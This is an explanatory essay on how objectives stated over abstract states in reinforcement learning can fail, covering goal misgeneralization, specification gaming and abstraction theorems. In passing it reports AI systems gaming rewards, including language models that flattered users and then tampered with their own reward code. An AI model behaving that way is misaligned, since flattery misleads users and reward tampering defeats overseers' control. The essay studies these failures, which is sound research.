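# When objectives specified over abstract states fail to carry over to the real world

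## What does it mean to state an objective over abstract states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Nearly every practical task has more possible situations than an agent could ever visit, so both the people who set the task and the agent that learns it have to group situations together. A state abstraction is a function that assigns each detailed state of the world to a group. Grouping saves a great deal of effort, but an objective stated over groups treats all members of a group the same. If the differences between them matter to the person who set the task, an agent can satisfy the objective completely and still do the wrong thing.

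Researchers have long studied state abstraction, and the definitions below are based on Li, Walsh and Littman's framework. Research on goal misgeneralization is much newer. In goal misgeneralization, a learned program "competently pursues an undesired goal" even though its designers specified the task correctly (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). We can often read these cases as failures of abstraction, in which the agent behaves as though two situations were the same when its reward depends on the difference between them.

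### A corridor with a coin

A small task illustrates the definitions. An agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a coin at either the left or the right end. The agent can step left or right. Stepping onto either end finishes the episode (one run of the task), with reward 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. Each ground state fully describes the situation by pairing the agent's position with the coin's, as in (middle, coin right). There are six ground states, and the agent has a decision to make only in the two where it is in the middle.

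The corridor is like a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game with obstacles, enemies and a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

The usual formal model of a task like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the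 assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

In the corridor, $\mathcal{T}$ is trivial, since every step succeeds and the coin stays put. The discount factor has no effect either, because one step decides the outcome. The part of the model that matters here is the distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) adds as a sixth element. It determines how often the coin lies on each side. A designer who trains the agent with the coin always on the right, and then moves it, has changed only $\rho_0$.

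A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare policies one needs two functions. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward for following $\pi$ from the start:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^{\pi}(s')\, \mathcal{T}(s,a,s'), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)).$$

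The first equation splits the expected return into the reward for the present step and the discounted value of the next state. A star marks values under the best possible policy, so $V^*(s)$ is the highest return an agent can expect from $s$. In the corridor, $V^*$ is 1 in both starting states because a policy that depends on the coin's position can collect it every time.

### Leaving out the coin's place

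A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ from ground states to abstract states. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the abstraction merges $s_1$ and $s_2$, and an abstract state is just the set of ground states that $\phi$ merges. For the corridor, take the abstraction that keeps the agent's position and drops the coin:

$$\phi(\text{position}, \text{place of the coin}) = \text{position}.$$

Six ground states become three abstract ones. The abstract state "middle" contains both (middle, coin left) and (middle, coin right).

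Dropping a variable is often harmless. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but its left-right position doesn't affect the best route, so an abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hallway reduces a grid of $N \times M$ cells to $M$ abstract states without losing anything important. The corridor abstraction is formally the same operation, but there the reward depends on the dropped variable.

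To plan or learn over abstract states, one needs rewards and transitions for them, and the standard construction is to average. Give each ground state $g$ a weight $\omega(g)$ between 0 and 1, such that the weights inside each abstract state add up to 1. The abstract MDP then has, for an abstract state $\bar{s}$,

$$\mathcal{R}_A(\bar{s},a) = \sum_{g \in \bar{s}} \omega(g)\, \mathcal{R}_G(g,a), \qquad \mathcal{T}_A(\bar{s},a,\bar{s}') = \sum_{g \in \bar{s}} \sum_{g' \in \bar{s}'} \omega(g)\, \mathcal{T}_G(g,a,g'),$$

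where the subscripts $G$ and $A$ mark the ground and the abstract process. Write $w$ for the weight on (middle, coin right). The rewards come out as follows.

| State | Reward for stepping left | Reward for stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| (middle, coin left) | 1 | 0 |
| (middle, coin right) | 0 | 1 |
| abstract state "middle" | $1 - w$ | $w$ |

In Abel and colleagues' setup, a theorist can choose any weights that form a probability distribution within each group. For an agent that learns from experience, the weights are roughly the frequencies with which it has encountered the ground states in each group. If the coin has always been on the right, $w$ is 1, and stepping right is always rewarded in the abstract process. This process accurately summarizes the agent's experience but doesn't represent the coin.

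A policy for the abstract MDP also gives a policy for the original task. The agent finds the abstract state it is in and takes the action prescribed there, $\pi(s) = \pi_A(\phi(s))$. The value loss of an abstraction is the expected reward the agent forgoes in the original task by acting this way instead of optimally. Abel and colleagues measure the loss of the policy that is optimal in the abstract MDP, which depends on the weights as well as on $\phi$. Abel's thesis also considers the loss of the best possible policy over the abstract states, a more forgiving measure because bad weights cannot increase it. The corresponding quantity for a single policy is its regret, the shortfall of its expected return (its total discounted reward) from that of the best policy in the same situation. An agent can have an excellent abstraction and still have high regret because it has learned badly.

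### Which objectives survive the grouping

Suppose a designer wants a certain reward $r(s,a)$, defined on ground states, and would like to state it over abstract states. That requires a function $\bar{r}$ with

$$r(s,a) = \bar{r}(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

and such a function exists exactly when $r$ never differs between two members of the same group. "Reach the exit" passes this test in Abel's hallway. "Reach the coin" fails it in the corridor under the abstraction that drops the coin. Stepping right from the middle should earn 0 in one ground state and 1 in the other, and $\bar{r}(\text{middle},\text{right})$ would have to equal both. No cleverness in the choice of $\bar{r}$ gets around this.

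The averaged reward $w$ is well defined, but it is a different objective. It is the average reward for stepping right under a particular mix of coin placements, so it becomes inaccurate when the mix changes. Stating an objective over abstract states therefore means choosing some $\bar{r}$ that ignores everything that varies within a group. Whether this is safe depends on the task. Even when all the states in each group have the same reward, good behaviour isn't guaranteed, because two states with the same immediate reward may lead to very different states. The theorems about which abstractions preserve optimal policies and values address this problem.

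### Three objectives and two abstractions

Discussions of these failures go wrong easily because the word "objective" has several meanings. It helps to keep three apart.

- The intended objective is what the designer wants, as a function of ground states. In the corridor, the designer wants the agent to get the coin, wherever it lies.
- The specified objective is the reward or goal that the designer actually writes down or gives in training. It may match the intention, as the coin reward does, or it may be something handier, such as a reward of 1 for reaching the right end.
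- The pursued objective is the goal that best describes what the trained agent does, including in situations it did not meet in training.

Papers do not always make these distinctions in the same way. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward $R$ the "intended objective" and the objective the agent pursues the "behavioral objective". This works in their experiments, where the training reward is what the designer wants, but it leaves no separate name for what the designer wants when the training reward differs from it.

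The pursued objective is a description of behaviour, and more than one description usually fits the same behaviour. An agent that always steps right may be "reaching the right end" or "getting away from the left end", and if the coin has always been on the right, "reaching the coin" fits equally well. If the agent still steps right when the coin is on the left, "reaching the coin" no longer fits. This is a distinguishing situation, in which a proxy goal (here, the right end) and the intended goal call for different behaviour. The other two descriptions still fit, and nothing that happens in the corridor will distinguish them.

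The specified objective depends on the designer's abstraction, and the pursued objective depends on the agent's. The designer's abstraction is the set of features of the world that the reward function can refer to. The agent's abstraction is the set of distinctions that its policy uses. An agent whose policy gives the same action in (middle, coin left) and (middle, coin right) has in effect merged those two states, even if its sensor readings differ between them. The agents in the CoinRun experiments learned from the pixels of the screen, where the coin was plainly visible, so a distinction can be available to an agent without affecting what it does.

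The fault can lie in the designer's abstraction or the agent's. If the designer rewards reaching the right end, the specification leaves out the coin, and an agent that masters the task as written will sometimes miss it. If the designer rewards reaching the coin but the agent learns only to step right, the specification is sound, but the agent has not learned to distinguish reaching the coin from moving right.

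### Telling the failures apart

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Both outcomes raise that face, so under this reward they correspond to much the same abstract state.

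*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, defines this formally. An agent with true reward $R$ misgeneralizes if there is some other reward $R'$ such that the agent acts as a maximiser of $R'$ in both the training and the test environments, while a maximiser of $R$ would act that way only in the training environments. The corridor fits this definition, with $R'$ as "reach the right end" and the coin on the right in training episodes but on the left in test episodes. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that this can happen with any learning system, not just reinforcement learning.

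*Capability misgeneralization* is the more ordinary failure, in which the agent acts incompetently in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues illustrate it in their slides on CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. An agent that wandered back and forth in a longer corridor and reached neither end would also be an example.

Specification gaming differs from the other two in that the reward was wrong in the situation where the agent failed. Suppose the coin is on the left and the agent steps right. If the reward function is "1 for the coin", it assigns 0 to that step, as the designer would want, so the reward is correct and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the reward function is "1 for the right end", the same step earns 1, so the reward is wrong and the agent has satisfied a bad specification. Someone who only watches the agent cannot tell which of these has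 happened.

An agent trained only with the coin on the right cannot tell the two reward functions apart either. Both give identical rewards in every such episode, so they produce the same training data and, with the same algorithm, the same agent. They differ only in the rewards they assign to situations that never came up in training. This difference determines whether adding episodes with the coin on the left would help. Under the correct reward, those episodes give the agent a reason to attend to the coin, but under the wrong reward they teach it more firmly to ignore the coin.

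The question gets harder when the reward comes from human judgement rather than a formula. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. It competently answered questions that its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues had conjectured that this was goal misgeneralization and not the result of a misspecified reward, though Ngo and colleagues call the example speculative. Settling the question would require knowing how the human raters scored such answers, or would have scored them. The conjecture holds if they would have marked the answers down but hardly ever saw any. If they would have rewarded a helpful reply to any question, the reward was misspecified.

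Papers also differ on how much the word "specification" covers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, where several goals agree on the training data and differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists under-specification as a frequent cause of goal misspecification, which it distinguishes from goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On that broad reading, the corridor agent fails because its designer specified the task badly by always putting the coin on the right. The narrow reading is more useful here because it reserves "specified objective" for the reward or goal itself and treats the choice of training situations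 as a separate decision. The question about the reward then has a definite answer.

That question does nothing to separate goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, since the reward is correct in both. There the issue is competence, and Langosco and colleagues try to make it exact. They compare two explanations of the agent's trajectories, that is, its sequences of states and actions. The "agent mixture" averages over reward functions that the policy might be pursuing, and the "device mixture" averages over policies that pursue nothing in particular:

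$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $d$ is a policy treated as a device, and each $\eta$ is a prior, a weighting of the candidates before any behaviour is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. Each candidate goal also has a probability proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The test for goal misgeneralization depends on the priors and requires a fair amount of behaviour. A single step to the right in the corridor is too little, because if the priors favour neither direction, both mixtures give it a probability of one half and the test is tied. A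 CoinRun agent that dodges every obstacle on its way past the coin provides much more behaviour.

Ngo and colleagues give a practical reason to care about the difference. An agent might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that estimates their reward. Better predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues similarly conclude that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

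A single agent can have both a flawed reward and bad generalization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in environments that allowed minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The flawed rewards explain the flattery, but the models generalized from flattery to tampering on their own, so correcting only the reward for tampering would not have removed the flawed rewards that led to it.

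## Which abstractions preserve optimal policies and values?

How similar two states must be before an abstraction can safely merge them depends on what the abstraction should preserve. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted previously proposed abstractions into five classes in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. Each class is defined by a condition that two ground states $s_1$ and $s_2$ must meet before the abstraction $\phi$ may merge them.

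| Class | $\phi$ may merge $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | $\mathcal{R}(s_1,a)=\mathcal{R}(s_2,a)$ and $\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}}\mathcal{T}(s_1,a,s')=\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}}\mathcal{T}(s_2,a,s')$ for every action $a$ and abstract state $\bar{s}$ | Every action pays the same and leads to each group with the same probability. |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and policy $\pi$ | Every action is worth the same, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. |
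| $Q^*$-irrelevance | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ | Every action is worth the same if the agent acts optimally afterwards. |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same best action, and $V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$ | The best action and its value agree, but inferior actions may differ. |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | $\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2)$ | The best action agrees, but its value may differ. |

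Model-irrelevance is often called bisimulation, and the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats the two as one condition. The condition is slightly circular because whether two states may merge depends on how $\phi$ has grouped the states they lead to, so one has to check a whole grouping at once. But the check needs only the rewards and transition probabilities. The $Q^*$, $a^*$ and $\pi^*$ conditions refer to optimal behaviour, which nobody knows before solving the task, and Abel and colleagues point out that having to solve the task first defeats the purpose of abstracting.

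Whether an abstraction meets any of the five conditions depends on the reward function. In the corridor, if the reward is 1 for reaching the right end, the abstraction that drops the coin meets model-irrelevance, the strictest condition in the table, because stepping right gives a reward of 1 and leads to the right end wherever the coin is. If the reward is 1 for reaching the coin, the same abstraction fails even $\pi^*$-irrelevance, because the best action is left in one of the merged states and right in the other. The theorems below therefore concern the optimum for the ground MDP's reward. If the designer specified the wrong reward, an abstraction can meet all five conditions and preserve the optimum for the wrong objective.

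### From finest to coarsest

The table lists the classes of abstraction from finest to coarsest. In any MDP, an abstraction that satisfies one condition also satisfies every condition below it.

Model-irrelevance implies $Q^\pi$-irrelevance by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, two merged states $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same value because each action gives the same reward in both. Now suppose that the states within each group have equal values with $k$ steps left. With $k+1$ steps left, an action gives the same reward in $s_1$ as in $s_2$ and leads to each group with the same probability, so the two states again have the same value. Letting $k$ grow gives equal $Q^\pi$. The argument works only for policies that act alike in merged states, since a policy that treated them differently could give them different values. "Every policy" in the $Q^\pi$ condition therefore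 has to mean every policy over the abstract states.

To show $Q^*$-irrelevance, we can start from any policy over the abstract states. Its Q-values are constant within each group, so the action with the highest Q-value is the same throughout the group. Switching to that action gives another policy over abstract states that is at least as good. Repeating this eventually produces an optimal policy, whose Q-values, $Q^*$, are also constant within each group.

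The remaining steps are immediate. If every action has the same optimal value in two states, then the states share a best action with the same value, which gives $a^*$-irrelevance. Dropping the requirement that the best action have the same value in both states leaves $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

The converse implications do not hold. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a small grid world in which some of the classes differ. Besides the coordinates X and Y, each state contains a colour and a counter, both of which take $d$ values. One action only advances the counter, always for a reward of −1. Another only advances the colour, and its reward is lower the higher the colour already is. A $Q^*$ abstraction can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the reward for advancing it. An $a^*$ abstraction can drop the colour as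 well, since advancing it is never the best action. The size of the state space grows with $d^2$ before any abstraction, with $d$ under $Q^*$, and not at all under $a^*$. The $\pi^*$ abstraction keeps only X.

### Planning, and the exception

If a planner solves the abstract MDP exactly, the resulting policy is also optimal in the original task under model-irrelevance, $Q^\pi$-, $Q^*$- or $a^*$-irrelevance, but it may not be under $\pi^*$-irrelevance. Walsh and colleagues restate this theorem from the 2006 paper. In their grid world, for example, planning over X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

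Abel also restates the theorem, yet a table in the same thesis lists a value loss of 0 for $\pi^*$-irrelevance, as it does for $Q^*$ and $a^*$. The two are compatible because the table gives the loss of the best possible policy over the abstract states, while the theorem concerns the policy that a planner finds by solving the abstract MDP. If all states in a group share a best action, taking that action in each group is optimal, so the best possible policy has a loss of 0.

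An undiscounted example with four states shows the gap. From $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ and action $b$ leads to $s_2$, both with no reward. In $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, action $a$ ends the episode with rewards of 10, 6 and 0 respectively, and action $b$ ends it with a reward 1 lower. The best policy takes $a$ at both $s_0$ and $s_1$, for a total reward of 10.

Action $a$ is best in both $s_1$ and $s_3$, so a $\pi^*$ abstraction may merge them. Give the two states equal weights. In the abstract MDP, the merged state pays

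$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 5$$

for action $a$ and 4 for action $b$. The planner correctly concludes that $a$ is the right action once it is there. At $s_0$, though, it compares a merged state worth 5 with $s_2$, worth 6, and picks $b$. In the original task this policy earns 6 and loses 4. The policy "always take $a$" is just as easy to express over the abstract states and loses nothing. An $a^*$ abstraction would have avoided the trouble by keeping $s_1$ and $s_3$ apart, because their values differ.

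The possible loss depends on the weights. With weight $w$ on $s_1$, the merged state is worth $10w$, so the planner chooses correctly only if $w$ exceeds 0.6. With $w = 0.01$, the merged state is worth 0.1, and the planner would give up the 10 for any alternative worth more than 0.1. So $\pi^*$-irrelevance puts no useful limit on the loss.

In some tasks no choice of weights helps. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which calls the $\pi^*$ condition "policy irrelevance", gives an example with two variables, X and Y. At X = 0, one action gives no reward and leads to a state with value 3, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 1. Both next states have X = 1 and differ only in Y. They share a best action, so Y is irrelevant to the optimal policy. Once the abstraction drops Y, both actions lead to the same abstract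 state, so the action with the immediate reward appears better by exactly 1 under every weighting. The agent chooses it and gets a total reward of 2 instead of 3.

Both examples go wrong because the abstraction removes a difference in value that an earlier decision depends on. When no earlier decision depends on that difference, merging states by best action can be harmless. Jong and Stone's main test case was a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. Until the passenger is on board, the destination affects how long the job will take but not which way the taxi should drive. If each destination has the same weight wherever the taxi is, averaging over destinations shifts the value of every route to the passenger by the same amount, so the comparison between routes stays correct.

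To avoid relying on such luck, Jong and Stone applied each abstraction only inside an option, which is a course of action with its own policy, a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. While an option runs, the agent ignores the variable that the abstraction removes. When the agent decides whether to start the option, it still sees the full state, so it can learn to avoid the option in states where the abstraction leads to bad actions. Each option also has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at every step, which lets the agent escape from a bad one.

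### Learning from experience

A planner has the abstract MDP in front of it, but a learning agent has only its experience. The best-studied case is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step. Over abstract states the correction is

$$Q(\phi(s_t),a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(\phi(s_t),a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a')\right],$$

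where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Walsh and colleagues report that under model-irrelevance, $Q^\pi$- or $Q^*$-irrelevance, the estimates converge and yield a policy that is optimal in the original task. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, they need not converge unless the agent's behaviour during learning stays fixed, but choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal whether or not they converge. Merged states have the same value for the best action but can have different values for the others, so the estimate for an inferior action drifts with the mix of states the agent has been visiting. That estimate stays below the one for the best action because the inferior action is worse in every merged state.

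Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, Q-learning can converge to estimates that favour the wrong action. In the four-state example, suppose that half of all episodes start in $s_0$ and half in $s_3$, and that the agent tries its less favoured action one time in ten. Even while the agent prefers $a$ at $s_0$, the estimated value of the merged state is only about 4.7, so the agent switches to $b$. It then rarely visits $s_1$, so almost all its visits to the merged state are to $s_3$, and the estimated value falls to about 0.9, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

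Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work here. Such methods compare whole policies by the return they earn in the original task, without assigning a value to each abstract state. In the example, a method that tries "always take $a$" from $s_0$ will measure a return of 10. Abel concludes more generally that being able to represent a good policy is necessary but not sufficient for learning one.

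### States that are only nearly alike

Exact equality is rare outside toy problems. Abel and colleagues therefore replaced it with similarity and asked how much reward the abstract MDP's optimal policy could then lose. Their central case relaxes $Q^*$-irrelevance: $\phi$ may merge two states if their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and $\text{RMax}$, the value loss from any starting state $s$ satisfies

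$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon\,\text{RMax}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that takes the abstract MDP's optimal action in each group.

In the proof, the squared term comes from summing errors over time twice. Averaging within groups introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$, which can recur at every later step, so Q-values in the abstract MDP may be off by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so the action it chooses may be worse than the best one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It may make a choice this poor at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

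At $\varepsilon = 0$ the bound is 0, which agrees with the exact theorem. For positive $\varepsilon$, its usefulness depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With $\text{RMax}=1$, no policy's value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a larger bound is uninformative, as Abel and colleagues note.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Bound on the loss at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Highest possible value | $\varepsilon$ at which the bound becomes empty |
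|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | 0.005 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most a fifth of the highest possible value, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the same similarity gives no guarantee. The bound then rules out total loss only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. Since Q-values can range up to 100 at this discount factor, they must match to within one part in 20,000 of that range.

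Relaxing model-irrelevance gives a weaker guarantee, which is surprising at first because the exact condition is the strictest of the five. If rewards and transition probabilities may each differ by $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\gamma(|\mathcal{S}_G|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}_G|$ is the number of ground states. Small errors in the probability of each next state can add up over all the next states there are. For a task with only 100 states, at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 1,800 out of a possible 10. The ordering of the classes belongs to the exact conditions, and one cannot carry it over to approximate ones without also letting $\varepsilon$ grow.

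These figures are worst-case limits, so the actual loss of reward can be smaller. In Abel and colleagues' experiments, approximate abstractions shrank a variety of tasks with limited loss of reward. But the worst-case figures offer very little to a designer who wants a guarantee for a long-running task.

Similarity also leaves it unclear which states belong together, because $s_1$ and $s_3$ may be $2\varepsilon$ apart even if both are within $\varepsilon$ of $s_2$. Abel's thesis avoids this problem by dividing the range of Q-values into intervals of width $d$ and merging two states if, for every action, their values lie in the same interval. Each state then belongs to exactly one group, and the loss is at most $2d\,\text{RMax}/(1-\gamma)^2$. However, two nearly identical states can remain separate if their values lie on either side of a boundary.

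### Translating actions as well as states

Every abstraction so far keeps the actions as they are. An MDP homomorphism, a notion that Ravindran developed, also translates the actions, and it may do so differently in each state. It consists of a map $\phi$ on states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from ground actions to abstract actions, such that

$$\mathcal{R}'(\phi(s),g_s(a))=\mathcal{R}(s,a), \qquad \mathcal{T}'(\phi(s),g_s(a),\bar{s}')=\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'}\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$$

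for every $s$, $a$ and abstract state $\bar{s}'$, where the primes on $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ mark the abstract process. If $g_s$ leaves every action unchanged, this is model-irrelevance again. An optimal policy for the smaller process, translated back through $g_s$, is optimal in the original.

In the corridor with the coin reward, none of the five classes allows $\phi$ to merge (middle, coin left) with (middle, coin right), but a homomorphism can. Here $g_s$ translates "left" in the first state and "right" in the second into "towards the coin", and the other two actions into "away from the coin". The homomorphism also merges the two ends that hold the coin into one abstract state and the two empty ends into another. Moving towards the coin from the merged middle state then gives a reward of 1 whichever side the coin is on, and both equations hold. "Reach the coin" can therefore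 be specified as an objective over abstract states without any averaging.

The agent still has to know which direction the coin is in to carry out "towards the coin", and $g_s$ contains that information. The abstraction now distinguishes between coin directions when it translates actions rather than when it groups states. An agent that learned the abstract policy perfectly but translated "towards" as "right" everywhere would behave just like one that had never represented the coin.

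The equations assume the original task is an MDP. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) drops that assumption and proves optimality bounds for agents whose situation is their entire history, so no situation ever repeats. This matters because grouping states usually destroys the Markov property. An abstract model can still support good decisions when it is wrong about the dynamics. In Abel's hallway, for example, the abstraction is harmless even though no Markov model over the abstract states predicts every trajectory exactly.

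### World models built from extended actions

Another way to decide what a state abstraction may drop is to keep what the agent needs to predict what its options, or skills, will do. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) gave necessary and sufficient conditions under which options tied to a state abstraction can still represent near-optimal policies in any finite MDP. That result concerns representation, whereas Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, wanted an abstract model accurate enough to plan in.

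They call an abstraction dynamics-preserving if, for every option $o$ and every state $s$ that the agent can reach,

$$T(s' \mid s,o)=T(s' \mid \phi(s),o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(I_o=1 \mid s)=\Pr(I_o=1 \mid \phi(s)),$$

where $I_o$ equals 1 if the option can start. Knowing the abstract state, in other words, is as good as knowing the ground state for predicting where an option will end and whether it is available. They prove that simulated trajectories in the abstract model have the same distribution as real ones if and only if this condition holds.

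The condition is stricter about transitions than model-irrelevance, because the abstract state must predict the full next ground state, not just its group. The abstraction can drop a feature only if the options make the feature's current value useless for predicting the future. One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with options that walked a fixed distance in one of eight directions. The learned abstraction kept the robot's position and body orientation and largely discarded its joint configuration.

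About rewards the condition is silent, and deliberately so. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris wanted one model that could serve many goals, so the abstract reward is an average over the ground states that an abstract state may stand for. It follows that

$$v^\pi(\bar{s})=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim G_{\bar{s}}}\left[v^\pi(s)\right],$$

where $G_{\bar{s}}$ is the distribution over those ground states. The model predicts the average value correctly and may be wrong about each case. If a skill costs nothing from one posture and 2 from another, and the two are equally common, the model gives a cost of 1 for both. Goals face a stricter limit. The agent receives the goal as a set of abstract states, so a goal that depends on a discarded feature, such as reaching the exit with one leg raised, has no exact counterpart in the model, however accurate its dynamics.

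For approximate models they bound the error in the value of any policy. If rewards are off by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_R}$ and the next-state distribution by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_T}$ (summing the absolute differences), then the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_R}+\gamma V_{\text{Max}}\sqrt{\epsilon_T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact rewards of at most 1 and a transition error of 0.01, this gives a bound of 0.9 out of a maximum of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. At the longer horizon, the bound again guarantees almost nothing.

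The theorem requires the errors to be small in every state that an abstract state may stand for, but the training method reduces the average error over the data the agent has collected. It does this by maximising the information that the abstract state and the option carry about the next state. A state that is rare in the data can have a large error without much affecting the average. The exact condition also covers only reachable states. If the coin in the corridor is always on the right, an abstraction that drops it is dynamics-preserving, because the coin's place in the next state is always known. Once some episodes start with the coin on the left, the same abstraction is no longer dynamics-preserving.

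### Aggregation that preserves average values

Model-irrelevance and homomorphisms require merged states to have identical rewards and transition probabilities into groups. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, ask for something weaker. In their framework an abstract state is a probability distribution over ground states, and these distributions form the rows of a matrix $P_\nu$. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between ground states under it and $R^\pi$ the vector of expected rewards. An abstract process with transition matrix $P_U$ and rewards $R_U$ is homomorphic to the ground process if

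$$P_U P_\nu = P_\nu P^\pi \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_U = P_\nu R^\pi.$$

The first equation means that averaging and then taking an abstract step gives the same result as taking a ground step from the average. Applying this equation at every step gives $V_U = P_\nu V^\pi$, so each abstract state's value is a weighted average of ground-state values.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such an abstract process exists for every policy if and only if every transition distribution in the task is a linear combination of the rows of $P_\nu$. Such a process can need fewer states than an ordinary homomorphism. In their example, every action leads to distribution $k_1$, distribution $k_2$ or an even mixture of the two. An ordinary homomorphism needs three abstract states because the three kinds of transition differ, but two are enough for this process because the mixture is a linear combination of $k_1$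 and $k_2$.

The method still searches over policies $\pi(a \mid s)$ defined on ground states and uses the abstract process only to evaluate them, so it does not justify ignoring distinctions between ground states when an agent acts. For a fixed number of abstract states, the computation grows with the square of the number of ground states instead of the cube. When the condition on $P_\nu$ fails, Zhao and colleagues subtract an error term from the abstract performance to get a lower bound on performance in the original task, and a second version of their algorithm maximises that bound.

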